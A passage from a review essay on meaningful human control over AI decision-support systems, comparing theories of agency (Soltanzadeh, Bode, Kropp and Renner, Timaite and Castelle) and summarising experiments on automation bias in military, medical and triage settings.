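It also depends on what happens while the agent waits. Delaying an email seldom does much harm, so the agent can hold a doubtful message until she has time to read it. An air-defence battery may have no safe option, since holding fire could let a missile through and firing could destroy an airliner. Control in advance therefore suits work where delay does little harm and people can correct mistakes. Where neither is true, the people who set the limits may know that they cannot foresee enough, and should then consider not using the system.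 Baum and colleagues likewise hold that organisations should put off deploying high-risk agents until the agents can meet the paper's requirements, and they suspect that current agents fall short.

### How to tell that an organisation lacks control

Organisations always have some influence over their machines, so a test of control must be one they can fail. Baum and colleagues require that a system's behaviour change when its agenda changes. An army could check this by forbidding launches in an air corridor and then simulating an object there. If the unit would still launch, the army does not control that part of its behaviour, even though it has forbidden the launch. How soon the behaviour changes also matters. If crews report that the software mislabels a certain aircraft and they still have the same software and orders a year later, the army has no working means of correcting the fault.

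An investigator could also test the unit's records by choosing twenty past launches and asking the unit to reconstruct why each one happened and who could have stopped it. If the unit can't do this, it can't learn from its mistakes, and nobody in it can give the explanations that answerability requires. The investigator should also ask whether the people named on the forms have the authority to suspend the system, because an officer who must answer for the unit but lacks that authority might have to explain a disaster they had no power to prevent.

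Finally, an army should decide before deployment what would make it withdraw the unit. It might set a limit of one mislabelled airliner in a thousand. If tests then found one in a hundred, and the army neither withdrew the unit nor gave it another way to identify aircraft, the limit would have no effect. An army that set no limit could not be faulted for ignoring one, but it would have no grounds to claim that it controlled the risk to airliners.

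## Governing by impact and relationships instead of human capacities

An army that cannot control the risk to airliners still has to decide what to change. If it places control in systems or organisations, it will look for the people who could have acted. Soltanzadeh would first ask which person, machine or rule makes the most difference to the outcome. This is the idea behind agency as impact, the view that an agent is whatever makes a difference to the activities of those who attribute agency. Writers in international relations, sociology and anthropology have proposed other relational accounts, and they disagree with Soltanzadeh about degrees of agency and about responsibility.

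In a summary published in the Asser Institute's *New Publication on Metaphysics of Agency* (2024), Soltanzadeh proposes replacing the capacity-based account of agency with one that treats agency as impact. Soltanzadeh compares philosophical categories to tools that suit some purposes and not others, and does not claim to have discovered what agency really is. The new account is meant to explain how people work with machines and to provide a foundation for governing technology.

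### Making a difference to someone

Having an impact is not enough to make something an agent. A small asteroid may hit a planet outside the Milky Way, but nobody gains anything by calling it an agent. A capacity theorist would exclude the asteroid because it has no intentions, while Soltanzadeh excludes it because it makes no difference to anyone who might attribute agency to it. He would also exclude an alien hermit who spends its life on a remote planet, even if it reasons very well, because it plays no part in any human activity.

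This reflects a pragmatist view of reality, which Soltanzadeh takes from William James and John Dewey. On this view, a person's reality consists of the things that enter their experience and play a role in what they do. People then attribute agency from their own standpoint, but only to things that influence their decisions or activities.

Suppose a doctor has an ultrasound image of a patient but sets it aside and makes a diagnosis from blood tests and X-rays. The patient then visits a second doctor, who relies on the image. The ultrasound machine's output is the same in both cases, but the machine is an agent only in the second because its output affects only that diagnosis. The same applies to people. If one company ignores a technician's ideas about responsible product design and another adopts them, the technician is an agent only in the second company's design.

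An entity's capacities still limit its influence, but which capacities matter depends on the setting, so no list drawn up in advance is sufficient. Decision-support systems count as agents whenever people use them and their output shapes what those people believe or do. A die also counts as an agent if someone rolls it to decide what to wear. *Can AI behave ethically during military crises?* (2026) similarly treats decision-support systems as active participants in military decisions.

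### Agents inside agents

Agency as impact is a relational account that allows agents to exist at several levels at once, whereas the hybrid-agency thesis gives agency only to relationships. In the air-defence unit, the radar is an agent because it affects what the operator perceives. The radar and its operator together are an agent because they affect what the commander believes. The commander is an agent because she decides to use the interceptor. The whole unit is also an agent because what it shoots down affects the tactics of other units and of the enemy.

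An investigator can move up a level by including more of what is present at the same time, such as neighbouring units, or by looking further back, to the engineers and officials whose past work shapes what the unit does now. Agents at lower levels remain agents when the investigator finds one at a higher level, so a court can examine the commander's conduct while an inspector examines the army that employs her.

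### Six channels of impact

Soltanzadeh distinguishes six channels through which an entity can influence a socio-technical system. The first four operate while people are using the system:

1. *Goal setting* is forming the intention that the system should achieve something, as when a doctor decides that a patient needs surgery.
2. *Sensation* is gathering information, for instance with a scanner or a radar.
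3. *Evaluation* is turning that information into something that can guide a goal, such as a diagnosis or a threat label.
4. *Action* is changing something in the world. It does not require an intention, so an interceptor acts when it destroys a missile.
5. *Design* is the engineering and manufacture of the technology, which affects what its users can do and how they have to work with it.
6. *Regulation* is setting norms by deliberation. It includes a supervisor's code of practice as well as legislation and treaties.

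One entity can use several channels, as when a surgeon makes the diagnosis and then operates. The channels also depend on each other. A medical team's decision to operate does not help the patient until somebody performs the surgery, and the meaning of cutting someone's skin depends on whether it happens in an operating theatre or a street fight.

The more impact a person or technology has on an outcome, the more agency it has, and time spent on a task is a poor measure of either. An operator who watches the radar for eight hours may have less influence over a launch than an engineer who spent an afternoon choosing a threshold. Goal setting has traditionally ranked as the highest degree of agency, which is one reason criminal law attaches so much importance to intent. Decision-support systems can change this ranking. If the commander of the air-defence unit must approve every launch, one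 who has time to check the system's recommendations and does so has more influence than one who follows them all.

| Channel | Who or what uses it | With a sceptical commander | With a commander who follows every label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensation | Radar and operator | The radar picture is one source that she compares with flight plans | The unit acts on the radar picture alone |
| Evaluation | Labelling software | A "hostile" label prompts her to check | A "hostile" label settles that the unit will launch |
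| Goal setting | Commander | She decides whether to destroy the object | She turns the label into an order |
| Action | Interceptor | It launches when her own assessment supports a launch | It launches whenever the label is "hostile" |
| Design | Engineers | Their thresholds affect how often she has to check | Their thresholds in effect determine which objects the unit destroys |
| Regulation | Officers who wrote the standing orders | The orders give her the time and authority to disagree | The order to destroy hostile objects connects the label to the launch |

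The second commander still makes the final decision, but Soltanzadeh would say that she has less agency than the software. Most of the influence over each launch has moved from goal setting to evaluation. Some has moved to regulation, because the label leads to a launch only if the unit has orders to destroy whatever is hostile. If the crews had orders to report hostile objects instead, the same software and obedient commander would destroy nothing.

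### Putting a number on influence

Degrees of agency are sometimes easy to compare. In Soltanzadeh's example, a group of tourists plans a route through a holiday town, and one domineering member usually gets their way. That person has more agency than the others, since they are all trying to influence the group by the same means. Soltanzadeh gives no scale for comparing influence exerted by different means.

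A natural measure is to change one contribution, keep everything else the same, and see how often the outcome changes. For the software's label, that would be

influence of the label = *P*(launch if the label is "hostile") − *P*(launch if the label is "friendly"),

where *P* is the probability of a launch for the same set of objects. With the obedient commander, the result is 1 − 0 = 1. Suppose that the sceptical commander launches at 40 per cent of the objects if they have a hostile label, and at 10 per cent if they have a friendly one, because her other sources convince her. The label's influence is then only 0.3.

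The measure does not distinguish the two commanders when it is applied to the commander's order. The interceptor launches if she gives the order and stays put if she does not, so the influence is 1 for both commanders. To distinguish them, the investigator has to vary the commander's own assessment of the object instead of her order, because the obedient commander does the same thing whatever her assessment. The score therefore depends on what the investigator decides to vary, and agency as impact does not determine that choice.

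Backups cause another problem. If two identical sensors feed the software and either is enough to produce the label, switching off one changes nothing, so each sensor scores zero even though the pair may score one. Soltanzadeh's levels can accommodate this, since the pair can be an influential agent even if neither sensor is. But it means that a system's degree of agency isn't the sum of the degrees of its parts. There is also no obvious way to compare an order that affects one launch with a threshold that affects every launch for ten years.

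*Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) instead defines degrees of agency by four conditions: interactivity, autonomy, adaptability and normativity. These are largely properties of the system, so a product could have the same rating in every hospital. Such ratings would be easier to compare, but they would miss the difference between the two doctors with the ultrasound image. *Extended Creativity* (2025) applies the work of the sociologists Werner Rammert and Ingo Schulz-Schaeffer to people who create things with AI. The two sociologists also treat agency as gradual, but they break an activity into smaller operations and ask who or what performs each one. This is closer to what a regulator can use, because it allows comparisons within one operation without a total for the whole system.

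### What a regulator would do with this

A regulator that relies on human capacities might require a trained commander to approve each launch. If inspectors found that she approved everything, the regulator might order more training. Soltanzadeh does not set out a procedure for regulators, but the account suggests that the regulator would instead list everything that contributes to a launch, find out which contributions change the outcome, and act on the most influential channel. In the obedient commander's unit, that channel is evaluation. The regulator cannot argue with software, so it would have to work through design or regulation.

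In the earlier example of the thousand airliners, software with a one per cent error rate labels about ten airliners hostile for each missile. A commander who noticed half of these mistakes would leave five uncorrected. The regulator could instead require a second type of sensor to agree before the software can display "hostile". If the second sensor had the same error rates but made its errors independently, both would mistake the same airliner for a missile once in 10,000 times (0.01 × 0.01), and the number of mislabelled airliners for each missile would fall from ten to 0.1. However, the unit would recognise about 98 in every 100 missiles (0.99 × 0.99) instead of 99. If the same fault can mislead both sensors, the benefit is smaller and may disappear.

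Design is a promising place to intervene because people who use complicated machines mostly use them as the designers intended. They learn from manuals and courses, so a mistake in a manual can spread to every unit that owns the equipment. Regulation can be just as influential, but Soltanzadeh points out that its impact depends on whether anyone can enforce the rules and hold violators responsible. Even a strictly worded ban may have very little impact if nobody enforces it.

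The regulator should make the change that would most reduce the harm. The most influential channel is a sensible place to start looking, but influence alone doesn't justify a change, since an accurate radar may have a great deal of influence and need no correction.

Soltanzadeh's list also omits cultural expectations and emotions. These influence decisions, but not through deliberation, and Soltanzadeh leaves them to empirical research. In a unit where crews regard checking a label as a sign of weakness, for example, a rule that allows them to check may have little effect.

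### Bode's spectrum of distributed agency

Bode studies habits of this kind. She holds that agency in military decisions is distributed between people and machines and arises in their practices, the regular ways they work together. She criticises the common engineering approach of listing what people and machines each do best and dividing the work accordingly. Engineers who do this assume that these strengths are fixed. But when a machine takes over part of a job, the remaining part changes, and the person may have to do something that people do badly, such as watching for a rare fault.

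Bode draws distributed agency as a line from human agency to machine agency and places five illustrative practices, P1 to P5, along it. A unit whose commander has ten minutes and a second source of information would be closer to the human end than one whose commander has ten seconds. Tracking a practice over time would show whether it is moving along the line. This matters because crews can come to accept an arrangement as normal by working with it, without anyone deciding that it is acceptable.

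Bode proposes that armed forces acknowledge distributed agency in their planning, map their practices along the spectrum, analyse where a tilt towards the machine is a problem, and write guidelines based on that analysis. A tilt may be tolerable when software sorts data but much less so when it nominates targets. Bode does not say how to place a practice on the spectrum. The Center for War Studies' *HuMach. Human-Machine Interaction* describes a project on distributed agency that she leads until July 2028, so the method may still develop.

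A single line has a drawback, though, because a practice can move towards one end only by moving away from the other. The air-defence operator can do more with her radar than without it, even though the radar also has influence. Bode points out that decision-support systems let people search enormous amounts of data for patterns, which they could not otherwise do. Two scales would show when a technology adds to human agency and when it displaces it. A map would also have to show how practices combine, since Bode expects people to work with several connected systems at once. Slight shifts towards the machine in each of five practices could together leave a person with very little agency.

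Bode's account also keeps more of the capacity-based view than its name suggests. In notes for a United Nations meeting in Geneva, Bode (2026) defines human agency as "the intentional capacity to take actions and affect outcomes". She calls human control nominal when people seem to perform important legal, safety and ethical functions but lack the time, information or cognitive capacity to do so. To improve the conditions they work in, she recommends giving users channels for reporting problems to the people who built and tested the system, and opportunities to compare its output with other sources. Organisations should also record concerns and pass them along the chain of command. The toolkit by Nadibaidze and Bode (2026), *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain*, addresses developers and policymakers as well as users. On this approach, even a qualified commander may be unable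 to exercise judgment if her unit gives her only ten seconds to decide.

### Co-agency and the boy with the wristband

Kropp and Renner (2026), in *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*, also think that agency arises between people and machines, which they call "co-agency" and apply to medical care. They discuss Noah, a boy in a composite case based on two research projects about psychotherapy with sensors. Noah learned to wash his hands at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Five years later he cannot stop, and his hands are inflamed. His therapists offer him a wristband that measures skin conductance and variations in heart rate, and gives him a gentle impulse when his stress rises. He can then use what he has learned in therapy to resist the urge to wash.

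The case shows that people, like machines, can behave automatically. Noah's washing began as a deliberate precaution and became almost automatic. The wristband is automatic, but it is supposed to help him decide for himself again. If it adjusts its own warning thresholds by learning from his data, the therapists will also find it harder to know why it gave a particular warning.

Kropp and Renner conclude that responsibility arises within the whole arrangement and that no single person or machine can fully take it on. The therapists depend on engineers for the sensors and on Noah's parents for what happens at home, and none of them understands everything. Kropp and Renner see the danger in this, which is that everyone may assume that somebody else is responsible. They offer seven guidelines in response:

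- People should be able to revise the design as needs and values change.
- They should watch for effects on other settings, such as pressure to use similar devices elsewhere.
- They should check what changes when a device leaves the research clinic, for example if a company moves children's data to an outside cloud service.
- Developers should keep testing their assumptions about causes, since skin conductance and heart rate can give conflicting signals.
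- Patients and therapists should remain able to manage without the device, as pilots practise landing without an autopilot.
- Specialists from several fields should consider how errors could spread through the arrangement.
- Designers should examine which kinds of human agency the arrangement supports or restricts.

These precautions are sensible, but they leave open whom Noah's parents should ask if the wristband fails. Kropp and Renner say they have no definitive answer to how responsibility should be organised, but their distinction between responsibility for what people ought to do and accountability for what has happened suggests part of an answer. Plausibly, nobody can make Noah's treatment safe alone, but someone may still be able to answer for a particular decision. Kropp and Renner stress that people or organisations, never an AI, authorise the use of AI. They also borrow the idea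 that people usually give the human "head status" and treat the tool as a complement. A clinic that chose a poorly tested wristband could therefore answer for that choice, even though manufacturers, parents and a shortage of therapists all influenced it.

### Agency as something people grant

*Agents without Agency* (Timaite and Castelle, 2025) argues that the common view of agency as a property of an AI model is incoherent. Drawing on sociology and linguistic anthropology, the paper contends that agency is something one party attributes to another, and that it makes no sense apart from accountability. It uses Nick Enfield and Paul Kockelman's account, in which agency has two dimensions, flexibility and accountability. Flexibility consists of controlling one's behaviour, designing it to achieve something and foreseeing how others will react. Accountability concerns how others respond, by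 evaluating the behaviour and recognising rights and duties to act.

Timaite and Castelle compared this account with six definitions of agents from 1990s AI research. All six included control over behaviour and the ability to design it for a purpose. Only Cristiano Castelfranchi's included any element of accountability, which was an obligation to return favours. The sample is small and deliberately selected, so it illustrates a tendency but doesn't measure how common that tendency was.

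Timaite and Castelle also reject talk of AI with "increasing agency". They quote the anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who wrote in 2001 that agency "is not a quantity that can be measured". This counts against both Soltanzadeh's degrees and Bode's spectrum, although one of Bode's definitions of agency comes from the same article. Soltanzadeh could reply that the degrees measure influence in a particular setting, and the launch example shows that people can sometimes measure this influence. Timaite and Castelle could accept the measurement but deny that it measures agency.

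"Incoherent" seems too strong in any case. An insurer needs to know how easily a material burns, even though society decides who pays for a fire. Similarly, a regulator may need to know how long a system can pursue a goal without help, whoever is accountable for it. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) describes AI agency without requiring humanlike mental states. Such a description can be useful, although Timaite and Castelle are right that it cannot by itself settle who should answer for harm.

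Their practical worry is "agency washing", in which a company avoids liability by blaming its "agent". *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) raises a similar concern from the opposite starting point, that current AI systems have no meaningful agency. On that view, a system's behaviour results primarily from design decisions, and calling it an agent draws attention away from the organisations that build, buy and use it. Timaite and Castelle would have public authorities decide, through a form of "social licensing", which systems people may treat as accountable agents and on what terms. They mention California, which has both granted and revoked permission for autonomous vehicles to operate.

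### Agents that nobody can blame

Oddly, Soltanzadeh's definition counts a die as an agent when it determines what someone wears. It also counts Hurricane Katrina as an agent for everyone whose plans the hurricane changed. Krause, in *Agency*, notes that Katrina caused great misery in New Orleans, but nobody holds the hurricane accountable. Krause thinks that one purpose of the concept of agency is to separate sources of activity that can be accountable from mere causes.

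Soltanzadeh answers that agents and bearers of responsibility may overlap only in part, and leaves for further research whether responsibility requires agency at all. This avoids having to blame hurricanes, but it is then unclear what the word "agent" adds. In the regulator's procedure above, one could replace it with "influence" throughout without changing the advice or making the channels less useful. The word might still remind people to look at machines and rules as well as operators, but it also gives companies a convenient label for their products after an accident.

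Defining agency partly by what observers perceive creates another problem. Soltanzadeh says both that an agent is whatever people perceive as one and that it must play a real role in what they do, but something can meet one condition without the other. Suppose that a filter removes small objects from the radar picture before the operator sees it, and that nobody in the unit knows about the filter. The filter affects every decision, but no one perceives it as an agent. A regulator has to go by the real role, because crews cannot correct for influences they don't know about.

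Timaite and Castelle face a different version of this problem, because what people consistently do may be unfair. An organisation might always blame the commander when its software mislabels an airliner. Bode uses Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for the position of someone blamed for decisions they had little influence over. If accountability depended only on how people attribute it, the commander would be accountable as soon as everyone blamed her. To say that they are wrong, we need a further standard, such as whether she had a fair chance to prevent the error.

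### Safety, responsibility and respect

Agency as impact offers the most practical safety guidance of the four accounts because it focuses on the change that would prevent the most harm. Bode adds a way to notice agency shifting towards the machine before an accident. Kropp and Renner's guidelines would help a clinic find faults but not rank them. A licence can also protect people if the authority tests a system first and is willing to withdraw permission.

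None of the accounts fully explains who is responsible. Timaite and Castelle put accountability first but need a standard of fairness. Kropp and Renner show why it is hard for one person to be responsible for everything. Bode's records and feedback channels would help an investigator learn what each person knew. A table of channels could also show that engineers and the people who wrote standing orders influenced the launch. It would not show whether they were at fault, because a person can have great influence and still take every reasonable precaution.

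Respect for the people affected is the hardest thing to explain if agency is defined as impact. Airline passengers have no influence on the commander's decision, so they are not agents within the unit. Their claim to her attention has to rest on the capacity-based account, which Soltanzadeh keeps for human rights. Bode worries that machines reduce the moral agency of both the people who use force and the people it affects. Kropp and Renner pay the most attention to the person affected. They count it as a failure if Noah's wristband stops the washing but leaves him unable to manage his feelings without it.

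### Capable people at another point

Acting through design and regulation still requires people. Engineers have to decide which errors are acceptable, and officials have to weigh the safety of passengers against the danger from missiles. Soltanzadeh describes regulation as deliberation and says that people can exercise high degrees of agency through both design and regulation. Control therefore still seems to depend on human capacities, but on those of engineers and officials rather than operators.

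If so, Soltanzadeh's objections to relying on capable operators should also apply to engineers and officials. Engineers reason with simulations and other software, so their judgments also emerge from interaction with technology. Officials can defer to a risk model, lose expertise and get tired. Soltanzadeh advises caution in studying human agency, to avoid falling back on capacities. One way to do this is to judge officials by their impact as well. An inspector would check whether a safety board's last ten recommendations changed any equipment and whether those changes reduced errors, rather than whether the board has qualified members.

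That would improve the oversight of regulators, but it does not explain why people should be the regulators. A program that wrote standing orders could have an enormous impact, and the idea of impact gives no reason to forbid it. Anyone who objects has to argue that people should decide what risks others must bear, or that those who decide must be able to give reasons and accept blame. Both arguments appeal to human capacities. The other accounts rely on these capacities more openly. Bode wants people to remain able to exercise their agency, Kropp and Renner leave the authority to introduce AI with humans, and Timaite and Castelle need somebody to grant a licence.

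Moving the capable human still makes a difference, because a safety board can consult airlines and passengers and correct its rules after a near miss. But the board cannot foresee every case, so some decisions will still reach the commander. How much protection she then provides depends on whether she behaves like the sceptical commander or the obedient one, and we cannot tell which from her rank and training.

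## Experiments on people who supervise or work with AI

Researchers can give people wrong advice and record whether they behave like the sceptical commander or the obedient one. These experiments test whether people can exercise control under particular conditions, such as having ten seconds to decide. They do not test whether control belongs to a person or to a whole system, because supporters of either view can accept the same error rates. After a bad result, someone who believes in individual control may want to redesign the overseer's job, while a critic may want to abolish it. To choose between redesigning the job and abolishing it, researchers need to change the conditions and test again.

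Most of the experiments concern automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or other evidence. It leads to errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm. The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is reliable.

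### Approving strikes and identifying aircraft

In the largest recent military experiments, people trusted the machine too little rather than too much. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a close replica of a decision-support system that armed forces use for targeting. According to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, 2,015 Israeli military personnel took part in two experiments. They were more willing to approve a strike based on information from human intelligence officers than from the software, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that the team found no evidence of automation bias, but warns that this is one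 study with clear limitations.

The result is evidence against the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a computer suggests. However, it compares trust in software with trust in officers, and people who trust software less than officers can still trust it too much. If participants approved 70 per cent of the strikes proposed by officers and 60 per cent of those proposed by software, they would show aversion to the software but might still be approving many strikes they ought to refuse. To measure automation bias directly, experimenters need to give participants advice that the experimenters know is wrong.

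*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) reports an experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. In May 2025, the cadets had ten or seven seconds to judge whether each aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then offered an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and the cadets could keep or change their answer. Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

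In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, and the public in 9.0 per cent. These figures include trials in which the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the AI was wrong, the cadets made this error in 8.3 per cent of trials and the public in 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

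Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that aversion is much more common than automation bias. This comparison is less secure, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, one would expect about 524 trials with AI advice, and the analysis covers 516. A cadet who was right, learned that the AI agreed and kept her answer would then count as averse to algorithms. Kahn and colleagues caution that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

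The researchers suggest that the cadets' training may explain their lower rate of automation bias, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The groups differed in other ways, and chatbots became common in the three years between the surveys. The cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 per cent, barely better than chance, so the public had more reason to take advice.

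The 2022 data come from a larger experiment that Horowitz and Kahn published in 2024, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. They proposed that people who know least about AI tend to reject its advice, people who know a little rely on it too much, and people who know more are better calibrated. Kahn and colleagues report that automation bias followed roughly this pattern. If so, a short introduction to AI could lead an officer who distrusts it to trust it too much. The result for experts is hard to judge, though, because only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly. The index of AI background depended more on people's experience of AI and how much they had heard about it than on those questions.

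Researchers for the Australian Army Research Centre put participants in realistic simulations of decisions about lethal force and concluded that people may give a decision-support system's data no weight. A commander who did this would make her own decisions, but without any information the system could have added.

### Doctors and the effort of checking

Some experiments on doctors have found much more deference. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the clearest example, a study by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent, and very experienced radiologists'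 from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent.

A real product should be wrong much less often than 12 times in 40, so these figures do not predict how many errors would occur in a hospital. But rarer errors would not necessarily be easier to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

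More recent medical work also suggests that experience helps. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a simulation with 20 radiology residents at two levels of training, in which the more highly trained residents had about a tenth the odds of automation bias that the others had. The sample was small, and residents read descriptions of breast scans instead of examining images. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, but wrong advice made them significantly less accurate than they had been without help.

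*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real clinics. A classifier did little better than chance at distinguishing the notes of doctors whose patients had used the chatbot from the notes of other doctors. This is good evidence that the doctors did not simply adopt the chatbot's assessments, but we cannot tell from it how often they would notice a chatbot's mistake.

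Researchers also measure automation bias in different ways. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, measures it by how often participants agree with the AI's recommendations. But someone who sensibly follows a good system will also agree with it often. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, discusses a stricter measure, which counts only cases where people abandon a correct initial judgement because of wrong AI output.

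People may accept wrong AI suggestions partly because correcting them takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if this took extra work, or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. Making suggestions as easy to correct as to accept may therefore help. The evidence on time pressure is less consistent. *Stuck on Suggestions* reports that the effect of time pressure on automation bias may depend on the task, so giving overseers more time may help in some jobs and not in others.

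### When checking adds more errors than it removes

A reviewer can also do harm by overriding correct recommendations. In a hypothetical example, software makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong. A reviewer corrects 15 of the wrong ones and accepts the other 35, but she also overrides 38 of the 950 correct ones. Her review therefore raises the number of errors from 50 to 73 (35 + 38).

The reviewer overrides only four per cent of the correct recommendations, which sounds cautious. But there are 19 correct recommendations for every wrong one, so her few mistakes on the correct ones outnumber her successes on the others. Let *p* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong ones that she corrects, and *f* the share of correct ones that she overrides. Her review reduces the number of errors only if

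*pc* > (1 − *p*)*f*, which means that *c*/*f* must exceed (1 − *p*)/*p*.

To improve on the software when *p* is 5 per cent, she has to correct wrong recommendations at more than 19 times the rate at which she overrides correct ones. Her actual ratio is 7.5 (30 per cent divided by 4 per cent). Improving on the software gets harder for a reviewer as it becomes more accurate. If only 1 per cent of its recommendations were wrong, the ratio would have to exceed 99.

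The calculation counts all errors equally, though some may be worse than others. The reviewer prevents 15 errors and adds 38, so her review is still worthwhile if each error she prevents is more than about two and a half times as bad as each one she adds. That could well be the case if she sometimes stops a unit from firing on an airliner and more often delays a justified launch by a few seconds, but it might not be if the delay lets a missile through.

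In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish three increasingly demanding ways for oversight to be effective. In the first, the human can take over when the machine fails or reaches its limits. In the second, the human can detect the machine's errors and decide whether to override it. In the third, which they call synergy, the human relies on the machine appropriately enough that the two together do better than either alone. The reviewer in the example detects some errors but falls well short of synergy.

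Synergy between people and AI seems hard to achieve. In a 2024 meta-analysis cited by Gaube and colleagues, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes an earlier randomised study in which access to GPT-4, a language model, did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning on written cases, although the model did well by itself. A later trial found a modest benefit when information arrived in stages, so the result may depend on how doctors and the model work together.

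A human and AI together can still perform better than the human alone. That may be enough for a hospital that would never let software decide by itself, but it does not support the claim that the human is there to make the software safer.

### Three measures of control that did not agree

A team of people and AI can make few errors even if no one in it has meaningful control. Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025), at the Dutch research organisation TNO, therefore tried to measure control itself. They proposed three components. Subjective control is how much people feel they control what the team does. Normative control is their ability to make the team follow an authority's guidelines, and moral control is their ability to make it act on their own values.

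They tested the measures in February 2021, when Dutch hospitals feared running out of beds for COVID-19 patients. Twenty-one people with no medical background played a doctor deciding where to send patients. In each round there were 16 fictitious patients, three intensive-care beds and six beds on a ward, and everyone else had to be treated at home. Participants did the first round alone. They then worked with an AI agent in three ways, in random order:

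- The agent gave information and advice, and the person decided.
- The person assigned some of the patients to the agent and decided on the rest.
- The agent decided on all the patients, using values that the person had given it beforehand.

In the last arrangement, the agent scored patients with a formula. A patient received one, two or three points for the severity of their symptoms. The agent then added or subtracted up to one point according to the patient's fitness and the participant's stated views on whether age, sex, marital status and profession should matter. A patient needed three points for a place in intensive care and two for a bed on the ward. For example, if the participant favoured patients who were older, female, married or in a caring profession, a single male librarian of 28 with moderate symptoms and low fitness would score 1.2, and the agent would send him home. If the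 participant had the opposite preferences, the same patient would score about 2.6 and go to the ward.

Van den Bosch and colleagues measured subjective control by asking participants how much control they had felt and how content they were with four randomly chosen decisions. Neither answer differed significantly between the arrangements.

Normative control did differ between the conditions. An expert had judged which decisions about each patient complied with the guidelines, and overall about 54 per cent of decisions did. Compliance was highest when the person and the agent divided the patients, and second highest when the agent only advised. When the agent made the decisions for every patient, compliance did not differ significantly from when participants worked alone. More simulated patients also survived when the agent advised or shared the patients with the person.

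On the moral measure, a decision scored +1 if it fitted the participant's stated values, −1 if it went against them and 0 if it was unrelated to them. Average scores were close to zero in every arrangement and did not differ significantly between arrangements.

The abstract claims more than this, namely that the measures were sensitive enough to detect the effects of team design, and that participants could exercise more control when the agent advised them or shared the work. But participants reported that when the agent decided everything, they liked the task less, found it less believable and felt less moral strain. Lower moral strain does not show that they felt less in control.

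The measures were meant to complement each other, so they could have disagreed even if each had worked. But at least two of them have problems. The expert, an ambulance nurse with over 20 years' experience, judged patients one at a time without knowing how many beds were left. A participant who saved the last intensive-care bed for someone sicker could break the guideline for one patient but do more good overall. Van den Bosch and colleagues believe many participants did this, though they cannot confirm it from their data. Someone exercising very good control might therefore score badly.

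The moral measure has a more obvious problem, because the average score was −0.14 even when the agent decided on every patient using a formula that included the participant's stated values. The formula gave more weight to the severity of symptoms, and there were only nine beds for 16 patients, so even patients whom the participant favoured often had to go home. Van den Bosch and colleagues accept that the measure was not sensitive enough. They think that asking participants about their values in the abstract was not enough and that participants needed to face concrete situations.

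The last of the three designs is the closest to anticipatory oversight, because the person sets the terms beforehand and the agent then acts alone. Van den Bosch and colleagues conclude that such prior control contributes little to meaningful human control, and mention an earlier study in which medical experts tended to distance themselves from an agent's decisions. However, their experiment is weak evidence against the proposal by Baum and colleagues. Participants answered a few questions once and could not inspect the agent's actions or revise its instructions afterward. Low compliance might also be due to the formula. The improvement over working alone may partly reflect practice, since everyone did the solo round first.

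### Feeling in control

Oddly, participants felt about as much control when the agent decided everything as when they made the decisions themselves. Psychologists who study the sense of agency, the feeling of causing one's actions and their effects, may be able to explain this. They sometimes ask people to rate their control. They also use indirect measures, such as how long the delay between a key press and its effect seems, since it tends to seem shorter when people have acted deliberately.

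*Empirical Foundations for Meaningful Human Control* (Tiebosch, 2024), a master's thesis supervised by Giulio Mecacci, reviews experiments on the feeling of agency when people share control with a machine. Wen and colleagues found in 2015 that people who had direct control but did badly at a task could feel less agency than people who did better with a machine's help, even though the help took away some of their control. The same group later found that a machine could override people's immediate intentions without weakening the feeling if it served their broader goal. Aoyagi and colleagues found that a machine that served people's broader goals could even strengthen the feeling when they took no direct action themselves.

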